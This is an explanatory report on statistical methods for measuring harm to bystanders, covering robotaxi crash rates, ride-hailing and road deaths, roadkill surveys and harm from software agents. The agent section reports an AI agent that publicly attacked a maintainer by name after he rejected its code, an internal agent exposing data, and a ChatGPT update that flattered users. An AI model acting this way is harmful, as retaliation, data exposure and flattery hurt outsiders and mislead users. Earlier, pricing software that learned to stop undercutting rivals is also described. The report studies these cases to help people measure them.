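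| Injuries | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (fleet from year 2) | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| City B (fleet from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Comparing A with B from year 1 to year 2 correctly gives 5 fewer injuries. But from year 2 to year 3 both cities fall by 5, so using A as the control for B shows no effect. A regression of this kind on the plain counts averages the two results and estimates 2.5 fewer injuries, when the fleet actually prevented an average of 6.7 per city per year. The remedy is to compare each city only with cities that have no fleet yet, as Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) describe in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*.

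Studies of robotaxis would be especially prone to this error because the fleets grow so fast. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's California mileage grew by an average of 15% a month, and by as much as 50% in mid-2024. A launch date is so poor a measure of exposure at that rate that a study needs mileage for each city and month.

Companies also choose which cities to enter. Waymo started in places with mild weather, and if such cities were already following a different trend, no estimator will correct the comparison. Changes in the data can also coincide with a rollout. In August and September 2023, just as regulators approved paid robotaxis across San Francisco, Inrix speed data showed the city's traffic getting faster when it normally slows down. SFCTA staff could find no event to explain this and suspect an error or a change in how the data were processed. Anyone using those speeds in a before-after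 study might have concluded that robotaxis relieved congestion.

### What ride-hailing did to road deaths

Uber and its rivals entered American cities one after another from 2010, so researchers have already tried this design on a similar service, but their studies reached opposite conclusions.

Greenwood and Wattal studied the arrival of Uber's services in California between 2009 and 2014. They found that deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by 3.6% to 5.6% after the cheap service, UberX, arrived, but that the effect of the expensive Uber Black was inconsistent. Ferenstein (2015) reported the finding in *Drunk Driving Is Down in California (Thanks to Uber)*, along with a police figure of only two drunk-driving arrests in San Francisco on the previous New Year's Eve. The arrest figure adds little evidence, since arrests depend on how many officers are looking for drunk drivers.

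Brazil and Kirk (2016), in *Uber and Metropolitan Traffic Fatalities in the United States*, studied the 100 most populous metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2014. They found no association between Uber's arrival and total road deaths, drunk-driving deaths or deaths on weekends and holidays. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, found that ride-hailing raised road deaths by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Driving, fuel use and delays also rose, and the effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport.

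The studies disagree partly because they count different deaths. Alcohol plays a part in roughly 30% of US road deaths. If ride-hailing cut those by 5% and raised all the others by about 6%, total deaths would rise by 3%, and both the Californian result and the 3% increase could be right. That can't be the whole explanation, because Brazil and Kirk looked at drunk-driving deaths separately and still found no effect.

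The measure of exposure probably matters more. All three studies relied on launch dates, which treat a suburb with a handful of Uber trips a week the same as a downtown with thousands. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis (2021) used monthly trip data from Uber for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Whether Uber was available explained less than 3% of the variation in how much people used it. Their estimates based on launch dates were inconsistent and statistically insignificant, but using trip data, they estimated that ride-hailing cut alcohol-related deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%.

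Anderson and Davis's result seems the most credible of the four, but it isn't conclusive. Uber supplied the data, and people don't use Uber at random. If ride-hailing grew fastest in neighborhoods where drunk driving was already falling for other reasons, estimates based on trip data would be biased, while those based on launch dates might not be. Their work is also a reason to collect detailed mileage data. SFCTA complains that the data robotaxi companies give California's regulators are too incomplete, inconsistent and redacted for policymakers to use.

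### Harm that no victim would report

An area-level comparison can find harm that the people affected don't know about. For example, if a petrol station's pricing software learns not to undercut the station across the road, drivers who pay more as a result will not file complaints. These drivers are third parties because the station is the software's user.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) studies pricing software at German petrol stations. The stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers knew each station's prices almost to the minute. They did not know which stations used the software, which became widely available in 2017, so they inferred adoption dates from how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to rivals. They searched each of these measures for a sudden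 lasting jump, known as a structural break, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of them jumped at about the same time.

None of these markers is the profit margin, so the study doesn't define adopters as stations whose margins rose, which would be circular. Stations might also have adopted the software because they expected better margins anyway. To address this, the team predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, since headquarters often makes the decision.

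Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the pricing software, but adopters with no competitor nearby gained nothing. This counts against the idea that margins rose simply because the software predicted demand better. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, as if the programs needed time to learn that undercutting each other was unprofitable.

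The inferred dates are the weak point, because a station that got a new manager or a faster till system could look like an adopter. Such mistakes usually shrink the estimated effect. But researchers could use the same approach to date a robotaxi company's unannounced software updates, by looking for sudden changes in how its cars brake or queue.

### A rollout in random order

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an area-level study that compares injuries before and after robotaxis arrived and includes control cities. The closest studies measure other outcomes. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of robotaxis to people who request them to estimate how a robotaxi ride changes a customer's later use of ride-hailing. Gridwise Analytics (2026), a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, compared five robotaxi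 cities with the whole country. Human drivers' trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in the robotaxi cities as nationally, and their hourly pay fell in three of the five cities while it rose nationally. This suggests that some robotaxi rides replace Uber rides, but it is weak evidence of causation because there are only five cities and Waymo chose them.

A city could produce much better evidence by randomly choosing the order in which districts get the service. Every district eventually gets it, and because the order is random, the districts still waiting are a fair comparison group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

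A city with San Francisco's 2,900 injuries a year could be divided into 24 zones with about 120 injuries each. Planners would rank the zones by their injuries over the past five years and split the ranking into four equal bands, from safest to most dangerous. Each quarter, they would open one zone from each band to the service, chosen at random, so the service would cover the whole city after six quarters. This prevents the company from starting with the easy streets and keeps a zone's unusually bad year from affecting when the service starts there.

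Trips and traffic cross zone boundaries. With only four scattered zones open, cars would have to drive through closed zones to be useful, so those zones would become partly treated controls. The city could limit these trips to a few named roads and treat those roads, along with a strip of perhaps 300 meters around each open zone, as buffers. Researchers would count injuries in the buffers separately. If injuries fell inside the open zones but rose in the buffers, the fleet would have moved harm rather than prevented it.

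The main outcome should be all injuries to people outside vehicles, whether or not a robotaxi was involved, counted from ambulance, hospital and police records. Researchers should also measure total traffic, bus boardings and ambulance response times, which can show extra driving, lost bus passengers and blocked streets long before there are enough injuries to analyze. City animal services could report dead and injured animals by zone. To judge whether a result is due to chance, researchers can recalculate it for thousands of other rollout orders the lottery could have drawn and see how often a difference at least as large appears. This accounts for local fluctuations without assuming that injuries follow a Poisson distribution.

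A phased rollout would reduce dilution but not eliminate it. Suppose a fleet that drives 2% of the city's miles works only in zones with a quarter of the city's traffic. It then drives 8% of the miles in those zones. At a rate ratio of 0.2, it still prevents about 46 injuries a year, but out of about 725 in the zones instead of 2,900 city-wide. The chance variation between two years falls from about 150 injuries to about 75. A reduction of 46 would still be too small to distinguish from chance variation, so the trial would need a bigger fleet, several cities or more years.

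San Francisco is a poor place to start, because Waymo already serves it and the state issues the permits. California's regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise to operate throughout the city in August 2023 with no limit on fleet size. SFCTA's *AV Permitting Framework Report* (2025) proposes permits that would expand in steps as a company meets performance standards. Regulators could choose the next zones by lot and use the standards to time each expansion, provided that the decision to expand does not depend on recent injuries in the zones still waiting. Otherwise, a quarter with unusually few injuries by chance could trigger the expansion, and the return to the usual rate would look like harm from the robotaxis.

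New York and Washington still had no commercial robotaxi service when they debated it in the spring of 2026, so either could easily have required the service to open in different parts of the city in a random order. A city can do this only before the service opens everywhere.

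## How much exposure rare harms require

Even a well-designed study can be too small. To compare two harm rates, researchers need enough exposure for the harm to happen several times, and the worst harms are the rarest. A new fleet could go years without a fatal crash even if it were more dangerous than human drivers.

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a true rate of λ per mile, the fleet would have λ*n* deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the zero, at the usual 95% level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

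*e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If no events occur in *n* units of exposure, the one-sided upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval would end at about 3.7/*n*. Dividing 3 by the number of events expected at the benchmark rate gives the one-sided bound as a ratio to that rate.

Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas, because it counted none there. The rule of three shows how different those three zeros are:

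| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Upper bound on the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The Los Angeles figure is strong evidence of a large reduction. In Atlanta, the cars could be 60% worse than human drivers and still have a clean record.

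Deaths are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, and no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. The human rate is about 22 per billion miles, so human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had none with probability *e*<sup>−1.1</sup>, or about one in three. The upper bound on the rate ratio is 3 ÷ 1.1, or 2.7. The count of zero is probably right, since the team reasoned that the news media would have covered any fatal crash missing from the federal reports, but over only 50 million miles it is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

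### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matched a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 ÷ 1.09 is about 2.75 hundred million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

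Kalra and Paddock, in a 2016 RAND study, estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes far more miles, and some of the study's estimates ran to hundreds of billions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove these cars safe before release.

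Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure, but they were carrying passengers in traffic rather than running a test. They had also been in at least two fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* dates the first fatal crash involving any fully driverless vehicle to January 19, 2025, in San Francisco. The next known one happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. The Dallas death that CBS News reported in August 2026 happened after that period and outside the five areas. There may have been others, since Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes.

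Each death raises the bound, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. With two deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 580 million miles to meet RAND's benchmark.

A better benchmark would count drivers in fatal crashes rather than people killed. Teoh and colleagues' rate of 22 per billion miles does, and it implies about 6 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's two crashes give a rate ratio of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but it isn't conclusive. Teoh's rate also includes faster streets than Waymos mostly use. If the right rate were half as high, two crashes would be unremarkable.

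With so few deaths, the details of each one matter. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) relays the company's account that an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. According to the crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the other car had passed the Waymo on the left. Leaving this crash out would halve the fleet's count, but a fair comparison would then also have to leave out human drivers involved in fatal crashes in the same way.

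### Detecting a change

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If *r* is the true rate ratio, a study that compares a fleet with a known benchmark needs enough exposure for the benchmark to predict this many events:

expected events = ((1.96 + 0.84 × √*r*) ÷ (*r* − 1))²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The formula gives about 10 expected events to detect a doubling of harm, 26 to detect a halving and 207 to detect a 20% rise. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 12 for a doubling. Detecting a halving takes more expected events than detecting a doubling because a halving produces smaller counts, which vary more in proportion to their size.

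Treating the human crash rate as known is reasonable when it comes from billions of miles of driving. Waymo's fleet, for example, had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human drivers in the comparison have covered more than about 100 million miles, adding more human miles barely changes the confidence interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fleet's small crash count.

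Dividing the expected events by the benchmark rate gives the miles needed:

| Type of crash | Benchmark per million miles | To detect a doubling | To detect a halving | To detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 2.6 million | 6.9 million | 55 million |
| Pedestrian injured | 0.34 | 29 million | 76 million | 610 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 47 million | 120 million | 990 million |
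| Death | 0.022 | 450 million | 1.2 billion | 9.4 billion |

Waymo's fleet currently drives 16 million miles a month. At that rate, it would take a week to detect a doubling of injury crashes and more than two years to detect a doubling of fatal ones. Detecting a 20% rise in fatal crashes from the death count alone would take 49 years.

### Why before-after-control-impact studies need more

A BACI study estimates its benchmark from three other counts, each of which varies by chance. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio of ratios is approximately the sum of 1 ÷ count over all four cells (impact and control, before and after).

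Suppose each cell would have *n* deaths without a fence, and the fence halves the number in the impact cell afterwards. The variance is then 3/*n* + 2/*n*, or 5/*n*. For 80% power, the logarithm of the effect (0.693 for a halving) has to be 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84:

*n* = 5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.693)² ≈ 82

The study therefore needs about 82 deaths in each of the three unaffected cells and about 41 in the fourth, for a total of 287. Detecting a fence that cut deaths by only 20% would require about 670 in each unaffected cell. At the rate of 0.5 collisions per km per year on the unfenced stretches of the Trans-Canada Highway, recording 82 collisions would require monitoring 27 km of road for six years before the fence is built, and the study would then need another six years of monitoring afterward.

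*A before-after-control-impact study of wildlife fencing along a highway* recorded 31 carnivore collisions, far fewer than the 287 needed. If the fences had halved those collisions, the study would have had about a 15% chance of detecting the change. Recording 287 at the same pace would take about 110 years.

Rytwinski and colleagues recommend at least four years or four sites for BACI studies of roadkill, and at least four years for before-after studies. Their meta-analysis excluded 11 studies because it could not calculate an effect from a total sample below four. These recommendations set a minimum for repetition but don't guarantee enough deaths. For example, four years of carnivore records from the Canadian roads would contain about 10 collisions.

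Overdispersion raises all these numbers. If the variance of the counts is twice the average instead of equal to it, a study needs twice as many events. If a software fault always caused crashes in clusters of three, 30 crashes would carry only as much information as 10 independent ones. After no crashes, the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of clusters, and so 9/*n* on the rate of crashes.

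Imperfect detection also raises the exposure required, because a study must record 82 deaths in each unaffected cell. With a detection probability of 0.27, as in the roadkill example, about 300 animals would have to die in each of those cells. If the counts are also overdispersed by a factor of two, about 600 would have to die. These figures assume that the detection probability stays the same throughout. If it changes by an unknown amount, a longer study won't fix the resulting error.

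### Finding nothing when detection is poor

If each dead animal has a probability *g* of ending up in the data, the chance of finding none of *N* dead animals is (1 − *g*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *g* is 0.3, the chance of missing all of 8 deaths is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or 5.8%, and for 9 deaths it is 4.0%, so finding none is compatible with up to 8 deaths at the 95% level. When *g* is 0.1, the limit is 28 deaths. For the small songbirds in the French trial, whose carcasses mostly vanish within the hour, a single daily survey that found nothing would be compatible with up to about 235 deaths.

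Ecologists who monitor wind farms developed methods for this problem because turbines kill protected bats and birds so rare that searchers often find no carcasses. A permit may allow only a few deaths, so the operator has to show that the true number is probably below the limit. As in a roadkill survey, searchers estimate the probabilities that a carcass lies in the searched area, remains until the search, and is seen. The US Geological Survey's software, Evidence of Absence, then uses these estimates and the number of carcasses found to calculate how probable each possible number of deaths is.

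In the simplest version, the analyst treats every number of deaths as equally plausible before the search. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that no more than *m* animals died is:

1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*m* + 1</sup>

With detection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 95% limits of 8 and 28 deaths, the same as before. It can also help plan a search. To be 95% sure after finding nothing that no more than five animals died, searchers need a detection probability of about 0.39. For a limit of one death, they need 0.78. They can raise the detection probability by searching more often, clearing vegetation or using dogs.

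Uncertainty about the probability of detection matters as well as its average. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is 0.3, but finding no deaths is compatible with up to 21 having occurred, compared with 8 if the probability were known to be 0.3. The limit is higher because finding none may mean that detection was poor. The software therefore uses a range of detection probabilities rather than a single estimate.

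The same calculation applies to Karlsruhe's record of no reported hedgehog injuries. If one injured hedgehog in a hundred led to a report to the city, the absence of reports would be compatible with about 300 injuries.

### Pooling operators and counting milder harms

Researchers could measure death rates sooner by combining data from several companies' fleets. For driverless cars, this would currently add very little to Waymo's data, because other companies publish few mileage figures or none. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, just over 1% of Waymo's total.

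Pooling can also hide important differences between operators. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly police-reportable crashes for Cruise's driverless cars and 64 for Waymo's. In 2023, Cruise had 38 and Waymo had 16. An average of the two would not have described either company. Waymo points out that safety researchers routinely pool manufacturers to study automatic emergency braking. Pooling seems more defensible there because those systems all do one narrow task. A pooled estimate for driverless cars is most useful as a starting guess about a new operator, to be replaced as that operator accumulates miles.

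Counting milder harms reduces the required exposure much more, because injury crashes are about 170 times as common as fatal ones in the human benchmarks. But a fleet's effect on minor crashes may differ from its effect on serious ones. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate ratio for crashes without injuries was 0.37, so using those crashes as a stand-in would have led to an estimated 63% reduction in injury crashes instead of the measured 81%.

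About 1.5% of the human drivers in police-reported injury or fatal crashes were in crashes that killed someone. At that rate, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have included about 2.7 fatal ones, and at least two are known. By this rough comparison, Waymo's injury crashes don't look unusually deadly, but two fatal crashes are compatible with a share anywhere from a tenth of the human one to nearly three times as high.

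### Near misses and other substitutes

A surrogate measure is an event that researchers count in place of the harm itself because it happens more often. For driverless cars, one example is the near miss, which is commonly defined using the time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car moving at 25 feet per second toward a child standing 50 feet ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers might count every encounter in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds.

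Surrogates work only if they translate into harm at the same rate for the fleet and for the benchmark:

injury rate ratio = near-miss rate ratio × (chance that a near miss injures someone, with the system ÷ without it)

Suppose a robotaxi reacts so quickly that it can safely pass closer to people than a human driver could. It has twice as many near misses per mile, but one in 10,000 of them injures someone, compared with one in 2,000 for human drivers. Its injury rate per mile is therefore 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, times the human rate. Comparing near misses would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous, even though it causes 60% fewer injuries per mile. The opposite error is also possible, since a car that keeps its distance from everyone it sees may have few near misses and still hit the people it fails to see.

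Researchers have to validate a surrogate against real injuries. Waymo's latest figures allow a small test of one surrogate, airbag deployments, which are less than half as common as injury crashes but easier to verify. If airbag deployments are a good surrogate, the reductions in these deployments and in injury crashes should be similar in each area.

| Area | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | Fewer crashes with any injury |
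|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 77% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 84% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 77% | 65% |
| Austin | 90% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 92% | 87% |

The two measures agree to within 12 percentage points in all five areas, which is encouraging, but five areas is a small sample and some crashes count toward both measures. Airbag deployments are also a poor measure of harm to pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set off an airbag.

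Simulation offers another substitute. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This method doesn't depend on new deaths occurring, but it covers only the kinds of crashes that human drivers have, so it can't include failures peculiar to automated cars, such as the one that led Cruise's robotaxi to drag a pedestrian.

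### Looking again as the miles add up

Companies publish updated results as miles accumulate instead of waiting for a fixed total. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its update at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 95% fewer at 271.3 million. Each new analysis raises the chance of at least one false positive. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers and researchers tested for a difference at the 5% level after every equal batch of miles, they would wrongly find one at some point about 14% of the time with five tests and 19% with ten.

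Repeated testing hardly matters for Waymo's injury crashes, because the reduction was 82% at all three updates, which is far too large for repeated testing to explain. It matters for deaths, where a single crash can change whether the result is statistically significant. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and evaluates an outcome only once a power calculation suggests there is enough data to detect a difference. That prevents some selective reporting, but it doesn't correct for testing the outcome again at later updates.

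One correction is to use a stricter threshold each time, such as 1.6% instead of 5% for five looks. Another is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which lets researchers check the data as often as they like. They keep a running score that compares two possible rate ratios, *r* and 1:

score = deaths × ln(*r*) − expected deaths × (*r* − 1)

If investigators allow a 5% chance of error in each direction, they keep counting until the score either reaches about +2.94, when they accept *r*, or falls to about −2.94, when they accept 1.

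For a doubling of fatal crashes (*r* = 2), Waymo's two fatal crashes against 6 expected give a score of −4.6. This test would have rejected a doubling in early 2026, when the fleet passed about 196 million miles. For a halving (*r* = 0.5), the score is only +1.6. It would reach +2.94 at about 393 million miles if there were no more fatal crashes, and each additional fatal crash would add about 63 million miles, or four months of driving at the current pace. These results depend on the same uncertain benchmark as before, and a test planned after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one announced beforehand.

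### Whether old miles still count

All of these calculations assume the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes that RAND's argument assumes an unchanging car and pattern of use. He still thinks its conclusion is right, because anyone relying only on accident-free miles has to wait a long time. Changing the car makes the problem worse.

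The software in driverless cars changes over time. In May 2026 Waymo recalled the fifth and sixth generations of its driving software, in up to 3,791 vehicles, because they could slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). Miles driven before a fix are evidence about software that is no longer in use, which is a reason to restart the mileage count after major updates, as Koopman proposes.

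Restarting the mileage count with each major software update would leave too few miles per version to study deaths. If Waymo made a major update every three months, each version would drive about 48 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes. A version only as safe as human drivers would then have a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

Giving older miles less weight is a compromise, but it also limits how much evidence a fleet can accumulate. Suppose each month of driving counts for 90% as much as the month after it. A fleet that drives 16 million miles a month would never have more than the equivalent of 160 million miles, however long it operated. That is about 3.5 expected fatal crashes. This is enough to show that a fleet with no deaths is no worse than human drivers, but far short of the 10 needed to detect a doubling.

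The best reply to the objection is that researchers can use different outcomes to answer different questions. In 48 million miles, human drivers would have about 180 injury crashes and 16 with an injured pedestrian, so researchers can test each version separately for a doubling of either. If these more common harms show no sign of worsening, they can then pool deaths across versions. Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures show how this might work. Waymo had 1.75 possibly police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. The ratio is 0.67, with an interval of about 0.38 to 1.2, so the rate may have fallen and almost certainly didn't rise by much.

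This reply is incomplete because an update could make rare, severe crashes more likely without affecting common ones. A fault that appears only in floodwater or beside a stopped school bus would barely change the total number of injuries. Waymo says it tests every new version before release by other methods, including simulation, and uses crash rates to check the process afterwards. Those tests and investigations of individual incidents will probably reveal such rare failures long before a harm rate does.

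## Harm to outsiders from software agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by sending messages, editing code, browsing websites or buying things. Its bystanders are the people who receive the messages, review the code or pay for the servers it browses. Researchers could in principle study harm to these people with the designs they use for fences and robotaxis. But agents have no agreed unit of exposure, their harmful actions don't leave physical evidence such as a carcass or a wrecked car, and many of the people affected don't know that an agent was responsible.

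### Choosing a unit of exposure

Researchers could measure an agent's rate of harm per task, hour, message or tool call (each time the agent uses another program), and the choice can change which agent looks safer. Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 tasks. The first makes 200 tool calls per task and harms 20 outsiders, and the second makes 20 calls per task and harms 10. The first agent does twice as much harm per task but only a fifth as much per call.

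What a tool call can do also changes over time. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of tools that let agents act directly, such as by editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. If agents' calls followed the same shares and only these tools could hurt outsiders, harm per call would have risen by a factor of 2.4 even if no agent had become more careless.

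The best unit for measuring harm to outsiders is probably the outward contact, such as an email to a stranger, a proposed change to someone else's code or a page request to someone else's server. But harm per contact can fall while total harm grows, as can harm per mile. If an agent's emails are half as likely as a person's to mislead the recipient, but agents lead to ten times as many emails, people receive five times as many misleading ones.

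No single company can count all the contacts between software agents and outsiders. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be too expensive, and the records are spread among companies that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where tools log only a sample, such as one data packet in 1,000, because there is too much traffic to record in full.

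Sampling of this kind would measure exposure well but would be nearly useless for rare harms. If each harm shows up in a single action and the company logs one action in 1,000, a log with no harms in it is compatible with about 3,000 harms having occurred, by the same calculation as for carcasses. Srikumar and Nguyen also want companies to monitor high-stakes agents most closely. That makes sense for preventing harm, but it would make those agents look worse in a comparison of recorded harms, because more of their harms would be recorded.

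### How some cases came to light

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bandwidth for downloading its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated crawlers collecting material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, so on average a bot's page view generated at least 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a person's. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, the surge of interest briefly filled some of the foundation's internet connections, and its engineers then found that crawlers had been using up the spare capacity.

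Daniel Stenberg, who leads the volunteer project behind the file transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's team could recognize many of the bad reports by their style but could not tell whether an agent had sent a report or a person had pasted it from a chatbot.

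In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent because the project wanted human contributors for that task. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh could tell from the agent's website that it was an AI, but not who ran it. An anonymous person later came forward as its operator.

Wikimedia had server logs, curl had a queue of reports, and Shambaugh could read the attack online. All three also had a large audience. A receptionist who spends an afternoon answering agents' booking requests has none of these advantages. Shambaugh might never have found out about the attack if the agent had written privately to his employer.

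Some harms are visible only to the operator. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent Meta used internally exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, and the users could not have noticed. Cases like these show that agents and crawlers can burden outsiders, but we can't calculate a harm rate from them because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

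### Incident databases and their gaps

The main public collections of AI harms are incident databases, which gather cases from news stories and submissions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that collects AI headlines automatically. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these databases mix separate news events involving any AI system, so they can't show how one particular system behaves.

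Rao and colleagues found other gaps in the report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each database has its own criteria, the term "AI incident" has no settled definition, and no central body receives reports. Participants in their workshops didn't know whether to report a model's bad behavior in the same place as an ordinary security flaw. They also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This bias made KitKat's death easier to count than a stray's, and it means that a database can grow because journalists have become more interested in AI.

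Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to record. If an agent wastes two minutes of each of 30,000 people's time, they lose 1,000 hours in total, but nobody loses enough to file a report. Rao and colleagues point out that some harms are invisible in any one person's experience. However, they limit their work to measuring AI systems and whatever interacts with them directly, which excludes many effects on outsiders.

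### Collecting reports from individuals

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes a public system modeled on those that collect reports of harm and malfunctions in other fields. It argues that a government could start small and expand the system over time, and that the reports would help regulators see where rules are needed. It describes reports from developers and downstream users. To cover harm to bystanders, a system would also have to accept reports from people who have no relationship with either.

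Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports about a single system from the people it affects and acting when a pattern emerges. They base this on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, in which officials investigate when a problem appears more often than expected. They also point to April 2025, when users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues want a permanent reporting system because less dramatic problems might not spread on social media.

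Pooling should work well for users but works less well for outsiders. Vaccinated people know that they had a vaccine and usually which one, whereas someone who receives an email may not know that an agent wrote it. Vaccine officials can also find out roughly how many doses people received, which gives them a denominator. In a hypothetical example from Dai and colleagues that is closer to the bystander's position, an activist organization collects complaints from people whom a bank's algorithm has refused a loan. The applicants don't need to know anything about the algorithm, because they know which bank refused them. For agents, the equivalent would be a label that shows which company's agent made contact.

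### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label or credential attached to an agent's actions so that the recipient can tell which agent acted and, ideally, who is responsible for it. Identifiers would help researchers calculate harm rates, because a website owner could attribute a burden to a particular agent and researchers could add up that agent's contacts to measure its exposure.

Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for software agents are neither standardized nor mature. They cite a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give an app access to their accounts, with separate credentials for agents. Hidden marks in AI-generated text are a weaker alternative, because users can easily remove them. Identifiers also threaten privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions may reveal whose agent it was even if the label contains no name.

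Voluntary identifiers would lead a study to underestimate harm. Suppose 80% of agents' contacts carry an identifier, but only 30% of the harmful contacts do, because careless and malicious operators don't bother. A study that used only identified contacts would estimate the harm rate at 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%, of its true value. A website could reduce this bias by requiring an identifier for some actions, although agents that pose as human visitors would still go unidentified.

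An identifier can also show which software was involved but not who can be held accountable for it. Shambaugh knew which agent had attacked him, so the case could be counted as harm from an agent, but he could not ask its operator to stop because he did not know who the operator was.

### Reporting duties in force

The reporting duties in force in late 2026 cover few harms of this kind. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The Act's reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed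 postponing the rules for such systems by more than a year.

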